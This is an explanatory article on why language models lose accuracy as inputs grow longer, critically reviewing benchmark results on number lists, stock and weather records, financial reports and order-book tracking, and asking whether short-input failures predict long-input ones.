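# Why language models lose accuracy on longer inputs, and whether short-input failures predict long-input failures

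## What does it mean for accuracy to fall with context length?

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it. People often use one to answer questions about material they supply, such as a contract, a year of share prices or a file of weather readings. The answers tend to become less reliable as the material gets longer. For example, a model may correctly pick out the hottest day from a month of readings but get the same question wrong when given ten years of them. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, says that accuracy and recall degrade as the input grows, and informally calls this "context rot".

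Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced NumericBench, a set of test questions about number lists, share prices and weather records, in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*. They reported that models generally scored lower on long inputs than on short ones, and attributed this to long inputs demanding a stronger ability to capture long-range dependencies, meaning links between distant parts of the text. They also argued that a model that fails on short inputs is unlikely to do well on long ones. How far these claims hold depends on how a tester lengthened the input, what the question required and how high the scores were to begin with.

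### Tokens and the context window

Context length is the number of tokens in a model's input. A token, the unit of text a model reads, is a word, part of a word or a few digits. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens using statistical patterns in ordinary writing, so it splits numbers without regard to their value. Li and colleagues give the example of 10000, which becomes "100" followed by "00". Because tokenizers differ, the same file has a somewhat different length for different models.

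The context window is the largest context length that a model accepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to a million and even ten million. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. The window must also hold the model's output, so the input can be at most 922,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for a model released in September 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be roughly 2,500 pages.

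A context window is the maximum length of input a model accepts. A model can accept a 2,500-page input and still answer questions about it badly, and researchers have found accuracy falling at lengths far below the advertised maximum.

### How a model uses earlier tokens

Most long-context models are Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The design's central operation is attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, a model that generates text compares that token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. For each comparison, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and scales the total down to get a score. A higher score means a closer match.

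A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of all the results, so that every weight is positive and the weights add up to one. Finally the model takes the average of the values, using those weights:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens

new content = sum of (weight of j × value of j)

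Suppose only three tokens are visible and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the new content comes from the highest-scoring token. In a longer input, more tokens share a total weight of one, which is one candidate explanation for errors on long inputs. A real model repeats this operation many times. The original Transformer ran eight versions in parallel in each layer and stacked six layers.

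Attention alone ignores word order, so the model needs a position encoding, which represents each token's position or the distance between two tokens. Liu and colleagues describe rotary encoding as the most common kind in today's models. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score for a pair of tokens reflects the distance between them.

The Transformer's design was supposed to make long-range dependencies easier to handle. Earlier networks, called recurrent networks, processed a text one token at a time. Anything in the first sentence that mattered for the last had to be carried through every step in between, and *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020) describes the memory of these networks as far from perfect. Attention connects any two positions in a single step, whether they are ten tokens apart or ten thousand. Vaswani and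 colleagues argued that shorter paths make distant links easier to learn. But the model still has to learn in training to give the right distant token a high weight, and it may not learn this, so long-range dependencies can still cause a Transformer to fail.

### One long link or a thousand links

A long-range dependency is a link between distant parts of the input that the model must use to answer correctly. For example, an input might list a share's closing price on 1,000 trading days, oldest first, and end with the question "On which day did the price first pass 60 yuan?" If the answer is day 12, the model has to connect the 60 yuan in the question with a record almost 1,000 records back. It also has to check that the price didn't pass 60 yuan on any of the first eleven days, but it can ignore every record after day 12.

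If the question is instead on how many days the price was above 60 yuan, the model must check all thousand records in the file and count the matches. Some of those records are far from the question, but many are close to it. If the model answers 412 when the correct count is 415, it may have failed to use some of the distant records, or it may have misjudged three nearby ones. Both mistakes can produce the same wrong answer, so a low score on a long input is weak evidence that distance caused the errors.

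Researchers class the first-day question as retrieval and the counting question as aggregation. Retrieval is finding a stated item in the input and reproducing it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) clarify in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that the term does not refer to search engines here. Retrieval can require matching an exact string, such as a date or a code, or recognizing a passage by its meaning, which is usually harder. Aggregation is computing an answer, such as a count, an average or a maximum, from many items.

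Multi-step reasoning adds another difficulty because the result of one step determines what the model must look for in the next. For example, one NumericBench question requires finding the day with the lowest closing price among the 45 days with the highest trading value. The model has to rank the days by trading value, keep the top 45, and then compare closing prices among only those days. If it makes an error in the ranking, it can get the wrong answer even if it compares the prices perfectly.

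These categories partly overlap. NumericBench classes the first-day question as retrieval, but it also involves comparing numbers, and if a price crosses 60 yuan five times, a model could mistake any of the four later dates for the first. Liu and colleagues also point out that most long-input tasks require some retrieval first.

### Two ways to lengthen a test

To measure the effect of length, a tester needs the same kind of question at several lengths. One way is to pad a short problem with material that the answer does not need. Du and colleagues took short problems that models solve well, such as school mathematics exercises, and split each into the evidence and the question. They put the evidence at the start, the question at the end, and filler in between, either essays by the investor Paul Graham or blank space. The mathematics stays the same as the input grows from a few hundred tokens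 to 30,000.

Padding can also resemble the relevant text. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) padded one relevant article with other articles from similar collections and shuffled the order. The model has to tell the right article from similar ones, as it would with a folder of real documents. Text that is in the input but irrelevant to the answer is called a distractor. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the distractors, the length, or both.

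The other way to lengthen an input is to add more of the data that the question is about. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds long lists out of short texts that each belong to one of a few categories, for instance positive or negative in tone. Its questions concern the whole list: which category is the most frequent, how many texts belong to it, and whether the balance shifted after a certain date. Adding texts doubles the length of the lists at each step, from 1,000 tokens to 4 million. Nearly every line matters to the answer, so there is hardly any filler.

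Enlarging the data adds work as well as length. A model that reads each record correctly 99% of the time, regardless of input length, would read all of 50 records correctly in about 61% of attempts, and all of 200 records in about 13%. Its measured accuracy would fall sharply with length, even though length has no effect on how well it reads each record. Bertsch and colleagues tried to keep the individual decisions easy by removing every text that two modest models both misclassified, which was never more than 0.635% of a collection. That helps, but small error rates still add up over a few thousand lines.

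A fall in accuracy on padded inputs is evidence of something different from a fall on enlarged data. Padding leaves the necessary work unchanged, so the tester can attribute the loss to length, distance or clutter. With enlarged data, the loss also includes errors from the extra counting and comparing. But enlarged data is closer to what an analyst does with ten years of prices, where most of the file is relevant. A user deciding whether to trust the answer may not care which cause is responsible, but someone trying to fix the model needs to know.

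### Measuring the fall

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% on short inputs to 60% on long ones, the absolute drop is 20 percentage points. The relative drop is the loss divided by the starting score, 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. A model that falls from 40% to 30% has half the absolute drop but the same relative drop.

Yang and colleagues argue for the relative measure, because a raw score on long inputs mixes two things: how good the model is at the task in general, and how well it copes with length. Their metric, LongScore, is

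(score at the longer length − base score) ÷ base score

where the base score is the average at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The fall from 80% to 60% gives −0.25. This is the right measure for comparing methods of training models on long inputs. It is less use to someone choosing a model, who would sensibly prefer one that falls from 80% to 60% over one that stays at 50% throughout.

Testers decide what counts as short. Yang and colleagues include inputs of 6,000 tokens in their short baseline, while Du and colleagues treat 7,500 tokens of filler as a long-input condition. A drop in accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows both lengths in tokens.

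Scoring rules can also cause part of a fall in accuracy. When the answer is a number, *Oolong* gives partial credit that shrinks by a quarter for every unit of error. A model that is off by 1 on a true count of 100 earns 0.75 points, and a model that is off by 10 on a true count of 1,000 earns about 0.06. Both errors are 1% of the true count, but the model scores far lower on the longer list.

Chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would give. On a multiple-choice question with eight options, as in most of NumericBench, it is 12.5%. Scores seldom settle far below chance, so a model that starts near it has little room to fall. Suppose a model scores 16% on short inputs and 12.5% on long ones. It has lost 3.5 points, a relative drop of about 22%, which is slightly smaller than the 25% drop of the model that went from 80% to 60%. But the weaker model has lost its entire advantage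 over guessing, while the stronger one has lost less than a third of its advantage and is still 47.5 points above chance.

Chance level matters most for the claim that failures on short inputs predict failures on long ones. A model that is guessing at 800 tokens will almost certainly still be guessing at 30,000, whatever the cause, so it is a poor test of the claim. The claim is worth testing on models that get a fair share of the short questions right and a fair share wrong.

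## What did the tests on number lists, stock prices and weather records find?

Three of NumericBench's data sets are long enough to test the effect of context length: lists of random numbers, daily share-price records from the Chinese financial website Eastmoney, and weather records from the data service Open-Meteo. The other three cover simple arithmetic, number sequences with the next term missing, and strings of mixed letters and digits. Li and colleagues released the benchmark in February 2025 and published a revised version that July in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The revision changed one group of questions and added two models, so a few scores differ between the versions.

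### The questions and the models

Each of the three long data sets comes with retrieval, comparison and summary questions. For the number lists, one retrieval question was to give the position of the first −3095. A comparison question was to find the smallest number between positions 20 and 80, and a summary question was to average the positions of the 30 largest numbers. Corresponding weather questions were to find the last date on which the dew point dropped below 9.15°C, the date of the highest air pressure among days with cloud cover under 9%, and the average temperature on days when humidity exceeded 78.56%.

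Comparison and summary questions both require aggregation, because their answers depend on many entries. Retrieval questions on the number lists also involve some extra work, because the lists don't label each entry with its position. A model that finds −3095 still has to determine that it is, say, the 64th entry.

Every question had eight options, one of them correct. The model received the instructions, then the question, then the data, and had to reply with a letter and no explanation. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used about five tokens per answer. That leaves no room for written working, and few people could average the positions of 30 numbers without writing anything down.

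Li and colleagues first tested ten models, all from 2024: five versions of Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, GLM-4-Long from the Chinese company Zhipu, DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The revised version of the paper added o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Three undergraduates, tested as a human baseline, scored 100% on all three kinds of question. Their score shows that the questions can be answered, but the paper doesn't give the number of questions they answered or the tools they used, so the score is a poor guide to how people would do under the models' conditions.

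### What counted as short and long

The file names in TreeAI-Lab's *NumericBench*, the public copy of the data, give the number of entries at each length. The token counts below are rounded averages from the paper and barely differ between the three kinds of question.

| Data | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 100 numbers, 810 tokens | 1,000 numbers, 6,600 tokens |
| Stock records | 150 records, 18,500 tokens | 300 records, 36,600 tokens |
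| Weather records | 200 records, 18,400 tokens | 400 records, 36,400 tokens |

A "short" stock file is almost three times as long as a "long" number list. The stock and weather tests therefore compare long inputs with inputs twice as long, and they don't measure how a model handles two weeks of prices. Only the number-list tests include inputs that most people would call short.

The records also contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to any one question. A stock record takes up about 120 tokens and has eighteen attributes, such as opening price, trading volume and turnover rate. To find the first day on which the closing price reached 61.76 yuan, a model needs only the date and the closing price.

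### Scores and the chance level

Most of the 2024 models did badly. GPT-4o scored 41.7% on number-list retrieval, with short and long lists combined, and 30.6% on comparison. Its best result was 64.2% on weather comparison, the highest score any of the ten models got on any of the nine combinations of data and question type. DeepSeek-V3 led on retrieval from number lists (47.2%) and from stock records (47.5%). No model scored above 19% on stock or weather summary questions.

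Random guessing would give 12.5%, but a guesser won't hit that figure exactly. If the probability of a correct guess is p and there are n questions, the standard error of the score is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 1,000 questions and a 12.5% chance of guessing each one correctly, the standard error is about 1.05 percentage points, so random guessing would score between roughly 10.5% and 14.5% in 95% of tests. Each length had only 500 questions, which widens the range to roughly 9.5% to 15.5%.

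Testing ten models on the nine combinations gives 90 scores. By this standard, 75 are above guessing and 15 are indistinguishable from it. Most of the 15 are on stock and weather data, including four on stock summary questions, three on stock comparison and three on weather summary. All ten models beat guessing on both retrieval and comparison with number lists. Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-scoring model overall, was at guessing level on every kind of stock and weather question.

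A model needs little ability to beat random guessing, though. One that knows the answer to 5% of the questions and guesses the rest would score about 17%, roughly what GPT-4o scored on stock summaries.

In the February version of the weather retrieval test, the questions were about the first date on which a reading crossed some threshold, and GPT-4o scored 15.4%, barely above chance. In the July version they were about the last such date, and it scored 48.8%. Nine of the ten models scored higher in July. The average input length was the same in both versions, so swapping "first" for "last" went with a larger change in GPT-4o's score (33 points) than doubling the number of records did (20 points). As a measure of how well GPT-4o reads weather data, the 15.4% depends heavily on the question.

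These results also come from older models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested newer models on the 100-number lists and reported 98.3% for GPT-5.4, between 66% and 69% for Gemini 3, and 33.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. That spread is strange for three leading models and may partly reflect how each was set up. The paper gave no scores for the 1,000-number lists.

### How far accuracy fell

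Li and colleagues published charts of each model's scores on short and long inputs, so readers can check how widespread the fall in accuracy is. In the table below, the columns for 2024 models show averages of those scores. They cover ten models on number lists and nine on the other data, because the service that ran Qwen2.5-72B couldn't accept the longer stock and weather files. All figures are percentages, with the short-input score first.

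| Data and question type | 2024 models | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, retrieval | 38.3 → 32.7 | 99.2 → 94.4 | 86.4 → 60.8 |
| Number lists, comparison | 25.9 → 26.2 | 95.6 → 73.4 | 87.2 → 41.8 |
| Number lists, summary | 26.5 → 20.7 | 88.0 → 49.2 | 80.8 → 43.4 |
| Stock, retrieval | 24.9 → 23.8 | 81.4 → 55.8 | 83.2 → 79.4 |
| Stock, comparison | 17.9 → 17.0 | 87.2 → 52.6 | 87.0 → 83.6 |
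| Stock, summary | 15.5 → 14.1 | 79.8 → 57.2 | 69.0 → 59.6 |
| Weather, retrieval | 38.6 → 17.8 | 90.0 → 66.2 | 96.8 → 90.4 |
| Weather, comparison | 34.3 → 28.3 | 98.8 → 69.0 | 99.0 → 98.6 |
| Weather, summary | 15.8 → 14.4 | 87.4 → 58.2 | 70.2 → 53.2 |

The 2024 models tend to score lower on longer inputs, but not consistently. The long score is lower in 62 of the 84 pairs of short and long scores, though many of the differences are tiny. Two scores based on 500 questions each have to differ by about 4 points near the chance level, or about 6 points near 50%, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. By that test, 27 pairs show a fall, one shows a rise (DeepSeek-V3 on number-list comparison, from 23.8% to 30.2%), and the other 56 are inconclusive.

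Nine of the 27 clear falls are in weather retrieval, where every model got worse. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 38.4% to 9.2%, slightly below chance, which suggests that it tended to pick particular wrong dates. Another twelve clear falls are in retrieval and summary on number lists.

The stock retrieval results are harder to explain by a general effect of length. As in weather retrieval, the model has to find a date on which some reading crossed a threshold, and the input grows from about 18,000 tokens to about 36,000. But average accuracy on the stock task barely changed. Low starting scores explain only part of this. DeepSeek-V3 went from 44.8% to 50.2%, GPT-4o from 38.6% to 36.4%, and Llama 3.1 405B from 26.6% to 27.0%. All three had room to fall, but none fell by more than chance could explain. Token counts can't explain why the stock and weather results differ, because they were about the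 same in both tasks. The difference could come from the questions, which were about first dates for stocks and last dates for weather, or from the different attributes in the two kinds of record.

The two reasoning models scored much higher than the 2024 models at both lengths, but all 18 of their scores fell on the longer inputs. On average, o3-mini lost 26 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 17. Their results show the effect of longer inputs more clearly than the 2024 models' results do because their scores started higher and had more room to fall. The two models also differed in how much they lost on each task. DeepSeek-R1 lost 45 points on number-list comparison and only 3 on stock comparison, while o3-mini lost 22 and 35.

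### Longer data also meant more work

NumericBench lengthens its inputs by adding data, which also adds work, and for some questions the increase is steep. In the summary questions on number lists, a model has to identify the largest or smallest 30% of the numbers, which means 30 items in a list of 100 and 300 in a list of 1,000. In the comparison questions with a range, the range runs from 20% to 80% of the list, so the number of candidates rises from about 60 to about 600.

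The answer options make this worse. In one printed example, the model must add up the indices of the 30 smallest numbers in a list of 100, and the eight options run from 1,564 to 1,577. In another, it must do the same for the 300 smallest numbers, and the options run from 146,721 to 146,738. Getting one item wrong would typically shift the first total by about 33 and the second by about 333, so a single error in either task will usually produce a total that isn't among the options. But the longer list gives the model ten times as many chances to make a mistake, and the model has to get a six-digit total right to within a few units. Accuracy would very likely fall even for a model that reads the thousandth number as well as the first.

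A rough calculation suggests that the extra work in longer number lists could account for the whole fall in accuracy, without any additional effect of length. Suppose that each entry has the same small chance of spoiling the answer, whatever the length of the input, and that errors are independent. Then multiplying the number of entries by ten raises the probability of a correct answer to the tenth power. On number-list comparison, o3-mini scored 95.6% at 100 numbers, so its expected score at 1,000 numbers is 0.956¹⁰, or about 64%. It actually scored 73.4%. DeepSeek-R1's expected score is about 25%, and it scored 41.8%. Both models also lost less accuracy than this calculation predicts on number-list retrieval and summary.

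On all six stock and weather tasks, though, o3-mini scored lower on the longer files than expected from a steady error rate per record. On stock comparison, for example, it scored 87.2% with 150 records, so the expected score with 300 was 0.872², or about 76%, but it scored 52.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in the same month, met or beat the expected score on five of the six tasks. Something else seems to have hurt o3-mini on the longer files, and it hardly affected DeepSeek-R1.

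The calculation is crude, because ranking a list ten times as long takes more than ten times the work, and errors in a chain of reasoning are seldom independent. It's still a useful check on the claim that falling scores reveal a weakness with length, because it accounts for most of these two models' falls without assuming any such weakness. Experiments that hold the work constant while the input grows are a better way to separate the effect of length from the effect of extra work.

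The amount the models wrote is consistent with this. DeepSeek-R1 used about 5,400 tokens per answer on short number lists and 10,500 on long ones, but its use barely changed on stock records, from about 4,600 tokens to 4,800. It lost the most accuracy on the type of data that required the most extra working.

### Irrelevant attributes and mixed strings

In one of two smaller NumericBench tests on the same question, Li and colleagues added two, four or six irrelevant attributes to each stock and weather record. The additions to the stock data included dividends per share and the highest and lowest prices of the past 52 weeks. The questions and the number of records stayed the same. Most of the five models tested (Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5-72B, GLM-4-Long, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o) became less accurate as the number of attributes rose.

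Adding attributes to each record is closer to a fair test of length than the main comparison, because the model has exactly as many days to check as before. If the new attributes take up as many tokens as the old ones, six of them make a stock record about a third longer. They also put more numbers next to the one that matters. Qwen2.5-72B couldn't be included with six extra attributes on stock records, or with four or six on weather records, because the inputs exceeded the limit of the service running it. The test is good evidence that unneeded material in a record can lower accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the extra numbers or the added length was responsible.

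The other test used strings of letters and digits, such as one beginning "effV2", with 500 strings at each length of 50, 100, 150 and 200 characters. The model had to count the numbers in each string, treating a run of digits like the 243 in "a243b" as one number. It had to give the exact count rather than choose from options, so there was no 12.5% floor from guessing.

| Length of string | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GLM-4-Long | Qwen2.5-72B |
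|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 18.2% | 13.2% | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| 100 characters | 6.4% | 4.0% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 150 characters | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 200 characters | 4.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

All five models lost most of their accuracy between 50 and 200 characters. The whole input, including the question, averaged under 200 tokens, which is a few lines of text, and these models routinely handle texts hundreds of times longer. The number of items to count grew with the input. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply on longer inputs even when the models have no trouble connecting distant parts of the text, which is a reason for caution about attributing errors on the much larger inputs in the main test to distance.

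### The explanation that Li and colleagues gave

Li and colleagues proposed long-range dependencies as the explanation in a single sentence and did not test it. They could have moved the relevant record nearer to the end of the input while keeping the length fixed, or checked whether models made more mistakes on distant records than on close ones. Without such a test, the scores are consistent with their explanation, but also with models having more work to do, having more irrelevant text to sort through, or losing count.

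The results across the data sets give little support to the explanation that distance is the main problem. If it were, the largest losses should come with the longest inputs, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.8% on comparison with 6,600-token number lists and 83.6% with 36,600-token stock files. The two tasks aren't equally hard, because the dates on stock records save the model from counting positions. This difference confirms that the type of task can matter more than the distance.

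The paper also lists five possible reasons for poor number skills in general. Tokenizers split numbers without regard to value. Training text may give symbols like the asterisk other meanings, so 246∗369 might look like a password. Models write the leading digit of a sum first, although people work from the last digit. Position encodings treat the 12 in 12 + 26 differently from the 12 in 26 + 12. Transformers also have theoretical limits on what they can compute. All five reasons would apply to a list of ten numbers as much as to a list of a thousand, so they might explain low scores but not the drop on longer lists. In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused several NumericBench tasks with later models and blamed a different mechanism, in which attention spreads over too many similar tokens.

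Li and colleagues also relied on looking at the charts to claim that a model which fails on short inputs is unlikely to do well on long ones. They did not calculate the correlation between short and long scores. Counterexamples are hard to find in their data, but many of the failing models scored at or near guessing level on the short inputs, so a good long score would have been very surprising under any theory.

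Two of their additional experiments suggest that a low score on short inputs can reflect the test conditions. When they let Llama 3.3 70B reason step by step, its retrieval score on number lists rose from 44.4% to 65.2% and its stock comparison score from 13.8% to 27.7%, but its stock summary score didn't improve. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the shorter data sets, its retrieval score on held-out number-list questions rose from 24.4% to 62.8%, while its stock retrieval score stayed at 14.0%. They didn't report the trained model's results on longer lists, so we don't know whether fixing a failure at 810 tokens also helps at 6,600 tokens.

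## Do newer models still lose accuracy on long financial, weather and other numeric data?

NumericBench's inputs stop at about 37,000 tokens, and the newest models tested on it date from early 2025. Other researchers have since tested models released as late as mid-2026, on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. They found that accuracy still falls on long financial data, most steeply when a model has to keep track of many changes as they accumulate. Results on other time series are mixed, and there is little evidence on weather.

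### Financial news and company reports

*Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts* (Gupta, Sharma and Zhao, 2024) showed a clear decline in accuracy on longer inputs for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The models received lists of financial headlines and had to find, for example, every article about a particular company. The lists grew from 116 articles at 4,000 tokens to 4,010 at 128,000, while the number of articles to find stayed between one and ten. Hard distractors, which are articles a model could easily mistake for correct ones, made up 10% to 20% of each input.

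The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing items:

F1 = 2 × correct items listed ÷ (2 × correct items listed + wrong items listed + correct items missed)

On the company question, F1 was almost perfect up to 32,000 tokens (0.99 at 4,000) but fell to 0.40 at 128,000. Some of that fall occurs because the longer list has more irrelevant articles that a model can include by mistake. For example, a model that always finds all five relevant articles and wrongly adds one in every thousand of the others would add about 0.1 wrong articles to the short list and four to the long one. Its F1 would drop from 0.99 to 0.71 even though it judged each headline equally well at both lengths. The drop to 0.40 is much larger, so the models probably also got worse at the task itself.

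Questions with two conditions were much harder. When the models had to find articles about a company since a certain date, or articles with a particular sentiment about a company, F1 fell almost to zero beyond 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, 42% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the company-and-sentiment question were degenerate, meaning it repeated itself or counted up through the article numbers. When the question specified only the company, 4% of its answers were degenerate. Both questions used the same headlines, so length alone can't explain the difference.

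*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on full annual reports rather than headlines, using 180 reports that US-listed companies had filed with the US securities regulator. There were three kinds of question. The first required the model to find several figures in a report and put them into a given formula, for example to measure profitability. The second asked how such a measure changed over time at one company, and the third compared several companies. Numerical answers counted as correct if they were within 5% of the true value. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

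| Model | Calculating a measure | Trend at one company | Comparing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 48.0 | 72.5 |
| o3-mini | 87.0 | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.0 | 44.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0 | 31.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 33.0 | 21.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 41.0 | 43.0 | 18.5 |

He and colleagues grouped all their questions by input length, including those on law, computer games and program code. The four stronger models (the first four in the table) scored well on shorter inputs and much worse on longer ones, and GPT-4.1 dropped noticeably beyond 128,000 tokens. The smaller models averaged low scores at every length, but the average covers ten very different tasks and hides some high scores. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, averaged 29% overall but got 84% of the financial calculations right, more than either DeepSeek model.

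The drops in accuracy are hard to interpret for two reasons. Some tasks have much longer inputs than others, so the long and short groups contain different mixes of questions. Also, when an input exceeded a model's context window, He and colleagues cut out the middle. The DeepSeek models had windows of 64,000 tokens, while the documents averaged about 250,000, so these models often didn't receive the figures they needed. GPT-4.1 had a window of a million tokens, so its decline is better evidence that long inputs reduce accuracy. In an additional analysis of the finance questions, meant to separate the effect of hard reasoning from that of long input, they still found a gap in performance.

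### Tracking an order book

The most demanding recent test is in *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street. They tested 30 models on twelve tasks. Six involve state tracking, which means working out how things stand after a long series of changes, and six involve predicting something from many past observations. The inputs run from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens for most models and up to 512,000 for five commercial ones: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

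One of the tracking tasks simulates a stock market's order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that are still open. Ten simulated traders place and cancel orders, and a trade happens whenever a new order matches an open one. The model is given the orders and cancellations but not the trades. It must calculate how many shares a new order would trade, and at what average price. Suppose the open offers are 30 shares at $101 and 50 shares at $102. An order to buy 60 shares at up to $102 would take all 30 of the cheaper shares and 30 of the others, at an average of $101.50. If the first offer had been cancelled, the correct answer would be 50 shares at $102, and a model that missed the cancellation would get both numbers wrong.

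In another task, the model tracks the number of coins in 500 piles, five on each of 100 tables, as coins are added or removed and piles swap places. At the end, it reports the number of coins in three of the piles. Each pile holds between 0 and 100 coins, and the score is 100% minus one percentage point for each coin of average error, so a model that is off by ten coins on average scores 90%.

The amount of information to remember stays about the same as these inputs get longer, and a patient person with a pencil could answer every question correctly. But a longer input contains more changes, so the work grows with the length, as it does in NumericBench. Yen and colleagues point out that missing one update can ruin the whole calculation. That is true of a missed swap, but a missed coin only makes one count wrong by one, so a low score on the coin task means the model has lost track of far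 more than a few updates.

Every model did worse on the tracking tasks at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000. The table below shows the five commercial models' results as z-scores, which put tasks with different scoring rules on a common scale. A score of zero is the average over all 30 models and all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and one unit is one standard deviation, or 23 to 35 percentage points on the tracking tasks.

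| Model | Tracking: 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | Prediction: 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
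| Simple baseline | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The five models had almost the same tracking scores at 8,000 tokens, but their scores were far apart at 128,000. That Gemini 3.5 Flash would lose about twice as much accuracy as GPT-5.6 Sol could not have been predicted from the short test. All five still scored well above the simple baseline, which is the score for an answer that requires no tracking. That answer is each pile's starting count in the coin task and the new order's own quantity and price in the order-book task.

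At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models compare much less favorably with the baseline. On the order-book task, the coin task and a third task about balls hidden under cups, they were often no better than the baseline and sometimes worse. The same models answered nearly all the retrieval questions correctly at that length.

The largest relative drop that Yen and colleagues report between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens is 80%, which would take a score of 50% down to 10%. This shouldn't be taken as typical. For some of the open models, the input and answer together exceeded the context window at 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B, for example, declined gradually on simple retrieval from 97% at 8,000 tokens to 60% at 64,000, then fell to zero at 128,000. Gemma 4 31B is a more useful example. Its retrieval score barely changed, from 100% to 99.1%, but its z-score on tracking fell from 0.31 to −0.46.

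### Limits on working and on code

Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for the tracking tasks. They wanted to know whether models can follow changes by themselves, since many real situations are too loosely structured for a program. But a short program could replay the orders in an order book without error at any length, so these scores are a poor guide to how well an assistant would do if it could write and run code.

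The open models also had a fixed token allowance for written working, with about 16,000 extra tokens for those that reason before answering, whether the input was 8,000 or 128,000 tokens. Many of the models that reason first copied out the changes one at a time and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. One Qwen model stopped partway through the 817th swap of the cups task. Each question in that task is about only one of 100 tables, so the model could have skipped about 99% of the swaps.

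This helps explain why Qwen3.5-35B, which reasons before it answers, did better than its base version (the same model before the training that turns it into an assistant) on short tracking tasks but worse on long ones. It scored 0.97 against 0.46 at 8,000 tokens, and −0.93 against −0.20 at 128,000. Written reasoning lowered the score once the model no longer had room for it. A larger allowance for reasoning wasn't enough to fix the problem. When the researchers varied it from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, scores sometimes improved up to 16,000 and then leveled off.

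Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps in the coin task from 10% to 90%. At short lengths, this cut some models' scores by as much as half, so swaps are much harder to follow than additions and removals. By 128,000 tokens, scores on both versions had converged at about 60%, which is below the baseline. At that score, answers are off by an average of 40 coins on piles that never hold more than 100.

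In the other variation, they listed the market orders from newest to oldest. This changed the score by less than three points for most of the models tested. A person replaying the orders one by one would find the reversed list far more awkward, so the models were probably not processing them that way.

### Predicting from a longer history

Longer inputs should make the prediction tasks easier. In one task, the model sees a record of rock-paper-scissors games and must estimate how likely each player is to choose each move next. If a player picks rock half the time, the share of rock will typically be about 5 percentage points off the true rate in 100 games, but only about half a point off in 10,000. A model could also match its short-input score by ignoring everything except the last 8,000 tokens, so a lower score on a longer history suggests that the extra material made its predictions worse.

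That argument doesn't apply equally to all six tasks. In one, the model learns how a reviewer ranks scientific papers and then ranks new ones, and the number of new papers grows with the input. The argument fits the financial tasks better. In one of them, Yen and colleagues give the model a series of past examples from anonymized market data, taken from a public forecasting competition, followed by a new case. The model predicts which of five ranges the next market movement will fall into. A second task uses social media posts about particular assets in the same way. In a third, the model reads news articles and estimates the probability of events such as economic developments, using questions from May 2026.

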